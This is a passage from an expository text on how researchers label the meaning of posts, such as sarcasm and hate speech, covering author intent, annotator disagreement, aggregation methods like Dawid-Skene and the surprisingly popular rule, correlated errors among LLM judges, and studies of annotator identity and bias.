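A denial is strong evidence when little is at stake, but it doesn't change the probability of abuse when everyone who meant the abuse would deny it. In this model a denial never counts against the author, so "I was joking" shouldn't be treated as a sign of guilt. But an author who really was joking has to point to other evidence to be believed. An admission remains strong evidence however high the stakes are, because nobody in the model falsely admits to abuse. Real people occasionally do, for instance to look tough in front of friends.

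An author's label for her own post is better evidence if she gave it before anyone accused her of abuse than if she gave it afterwards, because she had less to gain from it then. This is a reason to collect labels at the time of posting. Early labels would lose this advantage if platforms or courts accepted them as a defence, since people planning to abuse someone would then mark their posts as sarcasm with "/s" first.

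### Can researchers pay people to be honest?

Economists have designed payments that reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, a person's payment depends on how well their answer predicts somebody else's. A diner who had a bad meal has reason to expect that the next customer will have one too. If the payments are set correctly, the diner earns the most by saying that the meal was bad.

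Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln (actual share / predicted share)

If 40% of people give an answer that the group expected from 30%, each person who gave it scores ln(0.40 / 0.30), or 0.29. A second score rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do, so they should expect the group to underestimate it. Answering honestly therefore gives them the highest expected score.

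Both methods need several people who each know something about the same question, but only the student knows whether she was joking. A researcher could try pairing her with a reader and paying her according to how well her answer predicts the reader's. A standard scoring rule would pay her the logarithm of the probability that her answer gave to the reader's answer. The iSarcasm figures show what would go wrong. Annotators saw sarcasm in 70% of the tweets that authors called sarcastic and 13% of the others.

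Suppose the student was being sarcastic but can see that only one reader in ten will notice. Her expected scores are:

if she says "sarcastic": 0.1 × ln 0.70 + 0.9 × ln 0.30 = −1.12

if she says "not sarcastic": 0.1 × ln 0.13 + 0.9 × ln 0.87 = −0.33

The scheme works for authors whose sarcasm is obvious, but it rewards the others for lying about what they meant and reporting what readers will think. Researchers need those authors' reports most, because nobody else can supply the answer.

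The truth serum can still be useful for questions about groups. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about their own dubious research practices. Those who knew that their truth-serum scores would determine a donation to charity generally admitted to more. Nobody else could verify what any one psychologist had done, but they all answered the same questions, and their own conduct presumably affected their guesses about their colleagues. A similar survey might estimate how many of a thousand people who said "I was joking" had been serious. It couldn't identify them, and a small payment wouldn't persuade someone to confess if they would lose their account for it.

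### What other people know better

Some people who deny being cruel sincerely think better of themselves than they should. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed a model of when this is likely. According to the model, people are the best judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to observe and not especially flattering or shameful, such as anxiety. Others are better judges of traits that people badly want to have or to lack, such as intelligence, because self-esteem biases how people see themselves. For traits that are easy to see and less sensitive, such as talkativeness, people and those who know them judge about equally well.

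Vazire tested the model on 165 students by comparing ratings from the students themselves, their friends, and strangers with how the students did on tests and behaved in the laboratory. The students' own ratings were the most accurate for traits related to anxiety, their friends' ratings were the most accurate for traits related to intellect, and all three were about equally accurate for traits related to extraversion.

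The model covers lasting traits, not the meanings of single posts, so applying it to labelling takes some guesswork. It would mean asking the author whether she was nervous when she posted something, and asking other people whether the post was clever or spiteful. But the friends who judged the students' intellect better than the students did had known them for some time, and a crowd worker reading four words from a stranger doesn't have that advantage.

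## What does disagreement among annotators show?

Most texts have only one author, but researchers can hire as many outside annotators as they can afford and check whether the annotators agree. Of the three strangers who read "I love morning classes", two took it as sincere and one suspected sarcasm. One of them may not have been paying attention, the four words may support both readings, or the three may have different ideas about how students talk. The cause matters because researchers should discard a careless label, whereas a reasonable minority reading is evidence of how the post comes across.

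### Slips, ambiguity and standpoint

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "error" for lapses such as attention slips and "human label variation" for differences between annotators who are doing their best. Plank avoids calling such differences "disagreement" because that implies that the two sides can't both be right.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found both kinds of disagreement in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They had 509 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge how likely one sentence was to be true given another, a task called natural language inference. Fourteen gave ratings that bore so little relation to everyone else's that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski discarded them. Presumably these people weren't reading the sentences properly. Other disagreements came from the language itself, such as whether someone who swats something must do so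 forcefully, which more careful reading wouldn't settle.

Annotators can also disagree because their life experiences differ. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a project on aggression in gang-related tweets. Annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students.

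Researchers cause some disagreement by asking vague questions. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts ten reasons for disagreement into uncertainty about what the sentence means, gaps in the guidelines, and the behaviour of annotators. The different ideas of "sarcasm" in iSarcasm come partly from a gap in the guidelines. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes a more practical distinction between disagreement that shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time, and disagreement that doesn't.

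### Telling the causes apart

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's main experiment tested whether disagreement was just noise. They showed each pair of sentences to 50 people, who answered on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". The ratings should form a single hump if there were one right answer that people missed by varying amounts, and two humps if people were reading the sentences in two different ways.

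The researchers fitted two curves to the ratings for each pair, one with a single hump and one that could have several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. The held-back ratings matter because a flexible curve can always fit an extra hump to the ratings used to build it. About 20% of the 496 pairs had a substantial second hump. Most pairs had only one, so a single label would have described them well enough.

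When annotators' ratings of a sentence cluster around two values, the sentence may be ambiguous or the annotators may be of two kinds. To find out which, researchers have to follow the same people across many texts. If the same annotators keep grouping together, the cause is probably something about them, but if the groups change from text to text, the cause is more likely the wording. Asking an annotator the same question twice helps identify carelessness, since a considered answer should usually stay the same.

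Annotators may split between two readings even when only one is legitimate. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports a case in which annotators disagreed because they had difficulty imagining a different scenario, although typically only one label was correct. Readers may miss an irony for the same reason, if they can't picture a situation in which someone would say those words and mean the opposite.

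Filters for careless annotators can also remove careful people with unusual views. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski filtered out people whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's, but someone with an unusual and consistent point of view would also correlate poorly. The filter removed only 14 people here, but on a subject that divides people more deeply, it could remove a whole minority. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also left out a set of puns because some people don't appreciate them. That was sensible for their purposes, but it removed a likely source of differences between people.

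Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that annotators disagreed more when they had more context. They judged whether one word implied another, first with the words alone, then within sentences, then with a whole paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, people generally agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but they disagreed after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Longer texts may have tired them. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also suggest that people with little context fall back on the same default interpretation. If so, high agreement about a four-word post may show only that its readers share a default. The increase in disagreement is compatible with the earlier finding that context helps people identify sarcasm, because annotators can become more accurate and less unanimous at the same time.

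### What a majority can recover

Majority voting rests on a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) points out that when independent voters are each more likely to be wrong than right, a majority does worse than an individual.

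Voting lowered recall for the 28 emotion labels in this way, and it can do the same for irony. The table shows the effect of adding more voters if each reader has either a 70% or a 20% chance of recognising a particular irony.

| Readers voting | Majority right if each has a 70% chance | Majority right if each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 70% | 20% |
| **3** | 78% | 10% |
| **9** | 90% | 2% |

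An average across a whole dataset can hide this. Suppose three-quarters of the ironies are obvious, and each reader has an 80% chance of catching them, while the rest are subtle, with a 20% chance. One reader catches 65% of them overall, on average. If every irony were equally hard, nine readers with that average would catch 83% by majority vote. In the mixed set they catch 74%, and adding more readers can't raise this above 75%, because each addition makes the majority more likely to judge the subtle ones sincere.

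Majority votes can also contradict each other, even if each annotator is consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues imagine two groups of annotators who each label a different post containing the same phrase. Most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other don't, so a program has to learn that the phrase both is and isn't hate speech.

### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives the worst annotator as much say as the best. In 1979 Dawid and Skene, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. They were concerned with errors in patients' records, and *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* illustrates the method with anaesthetists rating patients' health. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for states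 such as boredom, sets out the procedure:

1. Guess the correct label for each item from the annotators' labels.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate that annotator's error rates.
3. Guess the correct labels again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met, for example a fixed number of rounds.

The method estimates each annotator's error rates separately for each category, so it can show that an annotator often misses sarcasm but seldom sees it where there is none. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated annotators, with three labels per item. When five annotators were experts and seven were mediocre, the method recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for majority vote. The gap was wider when annotators' errors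 depended on the category, at 88.1% compared with 79.4%.

But the algorithm has no true labels to check against. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls it "a popularity contest for labels", because it infers each annotator's reliability from their agreement with the others. Suppose most annotators make the same mistake. For example, Ann, Ben and Cara label 100 posts, of which 30 are ironic. All three recognise the irony in ten obvious cases, but Ann and Ben both miss it in the other 20, which are drier and which only Cara recognises. Nobody labels any of the 70 sincere posts ironic.

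If the algorithm starts from the majority vote, it counts ten posts as sarcastic. Ann's and Ben's labels match this guess exactly, but Cara seems to have wrongly labeled 20 of the other 90 posts as sarcastic, so the algorithm gives her "sarcastic" labels less weight. The guesses don't change, so it stops with Cara, the best reader of the three, rated the least accurate.

Starting from better guesses wouldn't solve the problem, because the wrong labels fit these votes better than the true ones do. The method assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. Ann and Ben each caught ten of the 30 ironies. If they had done so independently, about 13 ironies would have been flagged by only one of them, but none were. The method therefore favors the explanation that Ann and Ben were right and Cara flagged irony that wasn't there.

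Dawid-Skene doesn't always follow the majority. In one simulation in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026), most annotators were wrong more often than right. Majority vote failed to recover the true difference between two groups however many annotators voted, while Dawid-Skene partly recovered it. But these simulated annotators had no texts to read, so the simulation couldn't test what happens when annotators all misread a text in the same way, such as by taking a dry joke literally.

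### How many opinions are there really?

Language models make shared errors easy to study, because researchers can have many of them label the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 natural language inference items and treated the majority of 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

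effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right on 72% of items, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns was right on about 94%. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap.

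Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one test, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their three votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker models to a panel of stronger ones increased the independent evidence, but on that test the majority vote of the three strong models alone was still more accurate.

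*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that a weighted vote is the best possible rule if judges err independently given the true label, but that even with the best weights it can fall short if they don't.

### Asking annotators to predict each other

People's predictions of how others will vote can be used to overrule a majority. Drazen Prelec, who devised the Bayesian truth serum, proposed with colleagues to choose whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes this "surprisingly popular" rule.

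Suppose readers know from experience that when a post is written in a certain dry style, 20% of people suspect irony if it is ironic and 5% do if it is sincere. Whether they read a new post in this style as ironic or sincere, they should predict that between 5% and 20% of readers will suspect irony. If the post is ironic, 20% do, which is more than the average prediction, so the rule chooses "ironic" even though 80% of readers said "sincere". If the post is sincere, only 5% do, which is less than the average prediction, so the rule chooses "sincere".

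The rule works because it compares the actual vote with how people would have voted if the truth had been different. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that finding the right answer requires knowing that hypothetical vote. Like the truth serum, the rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In one study the paper describes, students willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign predicted that 61% of others would do it too, while unwilling students predicted 30%.

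Real readers may not know how often people miss dry irony. If a post would make the same 20% of readers suspicious whether or not its author was joking, readers' answers contain no information about the author's intention. This is true of the student's ironic post from a new anonymous account, so no way of counting votes can recover what she meant.

### Keeping the split

Instead of choosing a winner, researchers can keep the proportions as a "soft label". The student's post would be 33% sarcastic and 67% sincere, and a program would learn to output similar figures. A common penalty during training is cross-entropy, where *q* is the program's probability that the post is sarcastic:

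penalty = −(0.33 × ln q + 0.67 × ln(1 − q))

The penalty is lowest, at 0.63, when *q* is 0.33. A program that gave sarcasm a probability of 0.01 would get a penalty of 1.53, even though it would pick the majority's label.

Programs don't learn these proportions automatically. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trained BERT, an early language model, on single labels, its probabilities poorly matched the split in people's answers. It sometimes gave one label a high probability when annotators were divided, and sometimes spread its probability across labels when they agreed.

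A soft label is a good record of perceived meaning, but it is easily mistaken for the probability that the author intended that meaning. If 20% of readers recognise the irony in a subtly ironic text, a soft label of 0.2 correctly describes how readers understood it. A thousand such texts could all have soft labels near 0.2, even though every author was being ironic.

Soft labels also don't record which annotator chose which label, so a 50–50 split looks the same whether everyone found the text confusing or two groups were each quite sure of opposite readings.

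### A prediction for every annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues train a program on each annotator's labels instead of on the majority vote. A shared part of the program turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. A small separate part for each annotator then uses those numbers to predict how that person would label the post. Each separate part learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, while the shared part learns from all the labelled posts. If a single label is needed, the program takes the majority of the predicted labels.

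One program predicts how each annotator would label a post. It was tested on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which eighteen annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three people for each post. Its F1 against the annotators' majority was 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a program trained on majority votes. The difference is small, but the first program predicts all eighteen annotators' labels for every post, so its result depends less on which three happened to see it.

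On the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, the program did slightly better than the alternative on joy and sadness and slightly worse on four other emotions. Some of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than a hundred comments, so their parts of the program had very little training data. One remedy is to pool annotators who label alike. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does this by clustering them according to how often they agree.

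*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that lets its user choose whose predicted labels count. The user specifies a jury, for example by gender or politics. The program then repeatedly draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a comment, and combines the predictions. Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for a toxicity task, and their choices changed the outcome for 14% of comments. The program's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard program that gives one answer for everyone.

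A jury of selected annotators could recover the quiet ironies that a majority vote loses if the same fifth of annotators catch nearly all of them, but not if a different fifth catches each one. The labels alone aren't enough to identify the good readers, since someone who sees sarcasm everywhere also keeps disagreeing with the majority.

### Is the author one more perspective?

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) make the general case for perspectivism, objecting that datasets built on majority votes present one group's opinion as objective fact. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect many labels but still reduce them to one. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels when training or testing a program. Basile and colleagues apply this to medical judgments as well as matters of taste, citing a study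 of ovarian cancer slides in which agreement on grading had a kappa of only 0.25.

Weak perspectivism offers little protection against a shared misreading. One method that Basile and colleagues list is to collect labels from at least 12 people and discard any text without a statistically significant majority. With 12 people and two possible labels, at least ten must agree to pass the usual 5% test. If each reader has a 20% chance of recognising that a text is ironic, at least ten of the 12 will label it sincere 56% of the time. Those texts would enter the dataset with the wrong label, and nearly all the rest would be discarded.

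Strong perspectivism would at least keep the labels of the two or three readers who noticed, but it would also keep mistakes. Basile and colleagues, much like Plank, acknowledge that separating subjectivity from error is an unsolved problem. They also concede that perspectivism is expensive, doesn't fit many standard methods, and makes programs harder to evaluate because there is no single answer to score them against. Where only one label is correct, as with the crowdsourced inferences that people failed to imagine properly, including every label in the ground truth would be a mistake.

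Basile and colleagues write about "raters" who classify an object, and they give authors no special standing. Suppose the student labels her own post, and a researcher adds her label to those of the three strangers, so that two people say "sarcastic" and two say "sincere". Counting the student as one more reader may give her too much weight if the researcher is studying how the post comes across, since authors tend to overestimate how clear they have been. But the tally makes no sense as a way to find out what she meant, because the strangers are only guessing at her intention, and their guesses don't deserve the equal respect owed to different perspectives.

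A perspectivist could accept all this, since keeping every label is compatible with recording which one came from the author. It is also better than a majority vote that discards her answer. But the principle that minority views deserve a hearing doesn't explain why her answer matters, because it would matter just as much if every reader agreed with her.

### Predicting who will say what

The Learning With Disagreements competition has tested how well programs can reproduce annotators' differences. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that fifteen teams entered the third edition. One task was to predict the distribution of annotators' labels for a text, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. The table shows the lowest error on the second task beside that of a program that always gave the most common label. The rows use different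 error measures, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| What annotators judged | Number of annotators | Best error | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sarcasm, on a six-point scale** | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| **Irony, yes or no, in nine languages** | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| **Whether two questions mean the same** | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| **Natural language inference** | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

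Programs did well on the two datasets where the same four people labelled everything and explained their answers. On irony, the winning program predicted about 71% of individual labels correctly. Always giving the most common label was correct 68% of the time, and no other team did significantly better than that.

Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that irony was hard because there were so many annotators, but that can't be the whole explanation. The sarcasm dataset had more annotators, who gave about 37 labels each compared with 186 for irony, yet programs beat the simple strategy by much more there. A rating scale may make the task easier, because a program can learn that an annotator habitually gives high or low ratings.

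The winning team's program predicted an annotator's labels much better when it was shown examples of that annotator's earlier labels, while adding demographic details made almost no difference. This suggests that many differences between annotators may come from personal habits that broad social categories don't capture, although another team did get better predictions by using nationality and ethnicity. Nobody tested whether the programs could predict the labels of annotators they hadn't seen before, which they would have to do for most real readers.

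The sarcasm data came from Jang and Frassinelli's conversations with Steve, in which the writers had also rated their own replies. The competition had 872 annotators, the same as the number of observers, so the programs apparently never had to predict the writers' own ratings, even though the contest was about preserving every perspective.

### Models and people struggle with the same texts

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (October 2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers applied the same written instructions to 100 texts from each study. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less often.

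The models also tended to disagree with each other about the texts that the researchers disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much disagreement comes from the texts or the instructions, not from faults specific to the models. Clarifying one vague set of instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models, so some of the disagreement that a strong perspectivist would have preserved was confusion about the task.

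Expertise can reduce disagreement too. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 students labeled sentences from TED talks according to a theory of evaluative language. The students didn't reach high agreement despite a semester of practice, which may be partly because none of them were native English speakers. The LLMs did best when compared with a trained linguist.

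Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when people and models disagree. That is reasonable when the people and the models are both outside annotators reading the same text. Their claim that some texts have no ground truth is less convincing when the question is what the author meant and the author is available to ask.

They propose using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. This should work well for visibly ambiguous texts, but it will miss many subtle ironies. If three independent readers each have a 20% chance of recognising one, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three call it sincere, in which case they don't disagree and no one reviews it. The proportion missed would be higher with models that make the same mistakes.

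## Who should decide whether a text is offensive?

An offensive post can hurt someone, whereas missing a dry joke usually does little harm. The person hurt by a post may have as good a claim as its author or an annotator to say whether it was offensive.

Suppose a gay man posts "The queers have taken over my street again" on the day of a Pride parade, and means it fondly. A gay neighbour who follows him but has never spoken to him feels sick when she reads it, because people shouting that word once chased her down the same street. Later, an annotator labelling posts for hate speech sees only the text and marks it "hateful". The annotator doesn't know what the author meant or how the neighbour felt, but has no stake in whether the post is judged offensive.

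### Intention in platform rules and datasets

Platforms often write their rules as if the author's intention mattered. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024) quote four examples in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*, though the platforms may have changed the wording since. Twitter, now X, defined hateful entities as those that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. Meta wrote that context can indicate a person's intent, which can matter when someone reports a post as hate speech. Instagram sometimes allowed people to share hate speech to challenge it, and asked them to make that intent clear. TikTok's definition covered content that "intends to or does" attack people over attributes such as race or religion.

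These rules depend less on an author's intention than they first appear to. Twitter's wording was about organisations and other "entities", not single posts. TikTok's "or does" means a post could break the rule whatever its author intended. Instagram's exception helped only authors whose purpose readers could see, so it protected a post's public meaning more than the intention behind it.

Wang and colleagues also reviewed 42 English-language datasets built to train programs to detect abuse on social media. In 20 of them, the instructions to annotators mentioned intention. Annotators received some context in 15, such as the surrounding conversation or details of the user's profile, and had to identify the target in 14. Only three datasets had all of these features. Of the 20 that mentioned intention, 12 supplied no context, so their annotators had to judge intention from the post alone. Programs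 that receive only the text have the same difficulty. ToxicBert, for example, detects a threat in a remark about killing someone if they leave the dishes again.

Even with context, annotators need to know whose intention they are judging. Wang and colleagues point out that the person who shares a post may not have created it. Someone who shares a racist cartoon to condemn it has a different purpose from the cartoonist.

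Researchers who study hate speech regard intention as part of it. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, collected 98 definitions of hate speech, interviewed seven researchers, and had ten experts sort the resulting ideas into groups. This produced eight facets, one of which was the speaker's intention. But the questionnaire Sang and Stanton wrote for annotators concentrates on a post's content, target and impact, and has no separate group of questions about intention. Some questions still require annotators to guess what the author was thinking, such as whether the writer "probably fears women" or whether the post "tries to damage someone's reputation".

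### A court chooses between speaker and listener

Courts have to settle the question of intention when someone's freedom depends on it. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered Billy Counterman's conviction for making "true threats" of violence, which the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect. The state courts had used an objective test, which looks only at "how reasonable observers would construe a statement in context" (quoted by SCOTUSblog, a news site about the court). Counterman argued that his own state of mind should matter too.

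According to SCOTUSblog's *Counterman v. Colorado* page, the Court agreed with Counterman by seven votes to two and sent the case back. Prosecutors must show that the speaker had some understanding that his statements were threatening. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that under a purely objective test, people would hold back remarks that weren't threats for fear of being misunderstood and jailed.

But the Court didn't require prosecutors to prove that a speaker wanted to threaten anyone. They need only prove that he was reckless, meaning that he knew there was a serious risk of his words coming across as a threat and went ahead anyway. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, the recipient's perception determines whether a statement is a threat, and the speaker's state of mind determines whether the state may punish him for it.

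Recklessness depends on what the author believed about his readers, which researchers don't usually collect as a label. To do so, they would have to ask authors whether they had realised that someone might feel threatened. Many would honestly say no, since people who write sarcastically tend to overestimate how well their tone comes across. Others would say no because they were in trouble, so a denial made after an accusation is weak evidence.

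The decision covers criminal punishment for threats in one country. Deleting a rude post is a milder penalty than prison, so a platform may reasonably demand less proof. Kagan's worry still applies on a smaller scale, because people who keep losing harmless posts will presumably become more careful about what they write.

### What the annotator already believes

The objective test requires someone to act as the reasonable observer. In a dataset, annotators have that role, and their answers depend partly on what they know and believe.

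Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that several widely used hate-speech datasets were more likely to label tweets toxic if they had features of African American English, a family of dialects common among Black Americans. Programs trained on these datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or its author identified as African American. When the researchers made annotators aware that a tweet was in the dialect, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Some of the original labels therefore seem to have come from ignorance of how the author spoke.

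In a second study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were inoffensive and written in African American English, and five contained swearing but no prejudice. The annotators then answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation between annotators (the square of the correlation). The difference between Black and white annotators' average ratings (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5) accounted for only about 1%, partly because just 13% of the annotators were Black.

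The correlation with racist beliefs is less surprising than it looks. The scale measures attitudes such as denying that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts read "I don't get government benefits just for being white". People who agree with a post are unlikely to find it racist. Annotators' labels therefore depend partly on whether they share the author's opinions, so it matters who the annotators are.

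In the later study, Black and white annotators didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the five posts in African American English. Another 173 people rated a larger set of 571 posts, some of which also contained slurs or swearing, and conservatives rated the dialect posts in that set as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, a paper discussed below, cites both the earlier and later studies as evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to find the dialect toxic, but the later study didn't find this. With only five posts in the first comparison and fewer than a hundred Black annotators, it doesn't rule out a difference by race. Still, it suggests that hiring annotators by race may be a less reliable remedy than telling them about the dialect.

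### Would the people under attack judge differently?

If bystanders judge according to their own opinions, researchers might do better to ask the people whom offensive posts attack. Three large datasets give some idea of how much difference this would make.

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 Americans about 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings for each comment. Raters disagreed to some degree about 85% of the comments. That figure is high partly because the researchers sought disagreement by drawing half of the comments from a middle range of machine-assigned toxicity scores, where raters in a pilot study had often disagreed. The 85% also includes comments that one person called "slightly toxic" and the other four called "not at all toxic".

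The survey is more useful for showing who flags more comments. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait changed the odds that someone would rate a random comment at least "moderately toxic", with the other traits held constant. The last column of the table converts these odds into percentages, assuming a comparison person who flags 20% of comments.

| Trait of the rater | Odds compared with people without it | Share of comments flagged |
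|---|---|---|
| **Religion very important** | 1.84 | 32% |
| **LGBTQ+** | 1.64 | 29% |
| **Has been a target of toxic content** | 1.48 | 27% |
| **Parent** | 1.33 | 25% |
| **Racial or ethnic minority** | 1.13 | 22% |
| **Has seen others targeted** | 0.78 | 16% |

People who had been targets of abuse flagged more texts, while people who had only seen others targeted flagged fewer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the witnesses had become desensitised. Desensitisation would be a problem for professional annotators, who read abuse all day and are seldom its target.

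A majority vote gives members of a minority little influence even when they are among the annotators. About 16% of the people in this survey were LGBTQ+. If five annotators were drawn at random from such a pool, there would be a 42% chance (0.84⁵) that none were LGBTQ+ and only a 3% chance that most were. People outside the group would therefore nearly always hold the majority when judging a post that attacks gay people.

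Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested the alternative of hiring annotators from the groups concerned. They used a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had chosen a third of the comments because they mentioned African Americans and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

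The differences were mostly small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and didn't differ significantly from the African American pool's. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds of labeling a comment a threat were 29% lower than the African American pool's. But the control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to label a comment an insult. Since the differences ran in both directions, the two minority pools weren't simply more sensitive than the control pool.

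Goyal and colleagues also report that on about 12% of comments, a minority pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Identity may not explain all of these differences, because two groups of five people from the same pool would sometimes differ that much by chance, and the researchers don't report how often. Of the comments with large differences, 71% mentioned a relevant identity. But about two-thirds of all the comments did so by design, so 71% is not much more than we would expect if mentioning an identity made no difference.

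The recruitment process may have hidden some real differences. Raters had to score at least 75% on screening questions and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of this test, but raters still learned a common standard of toxicity from it before the comparison began.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a third dataset, which includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 Americans, balanced by age and ethnicity as far as possible, to judge every conversation. They dropped 19 for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A company expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label.

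The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In most of these (30% of the total), the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The crowd was more lenient even though each rater answered 16 questions about possible problems and a single "yes" counted as "unsafe". The experts wrote the company's guidelines, so they probably recognised breaches that ordinary people didn't know about or didn't mind. A company that used only the expert labels would enforce its own rules, but it couldn't claim to measure what the public finds offensive.

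These studies treat raters as representatives of groups, which is a crude way to find the people a text might hurt. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety (2023)*, an analysis of the DICES data, finds that race, gender and age affect ratings in combination, and that their effects also depend on the conversation's content. Kumar and colleagues tried personalizing Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring tool. Choosing a separate cut-off score for each individual improved its accuracy by 86% on average, while choosing one for each demographic group improved it by 22%. A person's group evidently doesn't account for most of what makes their judgments distinctive.

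Belonging to the same group as the target doesn't give an annotator the target's experience. A gay annotator who reads the post about the Pride parade may know more than other annotators about how people use the word, but he doesn't live on that street and wasn't chased down it.

### The same words from a different author

The word "queer" was once mainly an insult, but many of the people it insulted now use it for themselves, which linguists call reclamation. This makes it hard to label a text from its words alone, because a reclaimed slur can be friendly from one author and hostile from another.

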